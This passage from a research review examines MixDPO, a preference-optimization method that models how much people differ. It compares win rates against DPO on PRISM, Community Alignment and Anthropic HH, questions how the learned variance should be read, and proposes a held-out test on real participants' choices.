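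| Dataset and language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

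The gamma version gained 11.2 points in the first row but lost 11.1 and 16.7 points on Anthropic HH. The log-normal version was more dependable, though its gain was statistically significant only in the first row. An appendix reports another set of results in which DPO scored 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia and the gamma version scored 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points instead of 11.2. In those results, a log-normal distribution kept fixed during training scored 63.5% and a learned distribution scored 61.0% at the learning rate used in the table, so the gain evidently did not require learning how much people differ.

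These win rates measure the quality of new answers as judged by another language model, not how well MixDPO predicts human choices. Imai and colleagues also measured how much more probable the trained model made the human-preferred answer than the rejected one. On PRISM with Pythia, this margin was higher on average than DPO's across the groups examined, including those defined by age, gender and education. But, as with EM-DPO, a wider margin does not necessarily mean more correct predictions.

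Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of the learned β as a measure of how diverse a dataset's preferences are. The variance tended to be lowest for Anthropic HH and highest for Community Alignment, a plausible ordering. But it also depends on the scale of β, which is arbitrary. Halving every β and doubling every utility gap would leave the model's predictions unchanged but cut the variance to a quarter. With the gamma distribution, Anthropic HH also had a lower average β, so its lower variance may partly reflect a different scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that differences in answer length can change a fitted scale even when the strength of preference is the same.

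### Evidence from real disagreement

Economists have fitted mixtures to real choices in areas such as transport, health care and consumer demand. The studies discussed earlier, of Danish travel routes and of products such as pizza and holidays, compared mixtures with one another by how well they fit the choices used to estimate them. These studies are good evidence that the form of a mixture matters, but they don't measure how much better a mixture predicts new choices than a single model does.

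PRISM could provide such a test for language models because it records who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) trained a single reward model on 21,474 PRISM comparisons from 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others. The model correctly predicted 64.0% of their choices, about three percentage points more than a model about one-fourteenth its size. The remaining errors include noise and disagreement between people, so the result doesn't show how much a mixture could improve prediction. To tell new people apart, a mixture would also need some of their answers.

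The full set of 26,876 comparisons came from 1,391 people, an average of 19 each. *Drift* (2025) reports a maximum of 50 per person and describes this as too few to build a reliable reward model for each individual. Grouping people into types could make better use of so few answers, but only if a small number of types captures most of the differences between individuals.

Some tests that use PRISM replace its participants' choices with simulated ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used a language model to simulate 1,500 users from the participants' descriptions of themselves, producing about 110,000 preferences. Simulated users are probably easier to predict from those descriptions than the real participants would be.

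None of these language-model experiments compares a finite mixture with a single model on held-out choices by real people who disagree. Researchers could make a first attempt with the existing PRISM data by fitting both models to some of each participant's choices and testing them on the rest. They should fit the mixture from enough random starts to check that it produces the same types each time.
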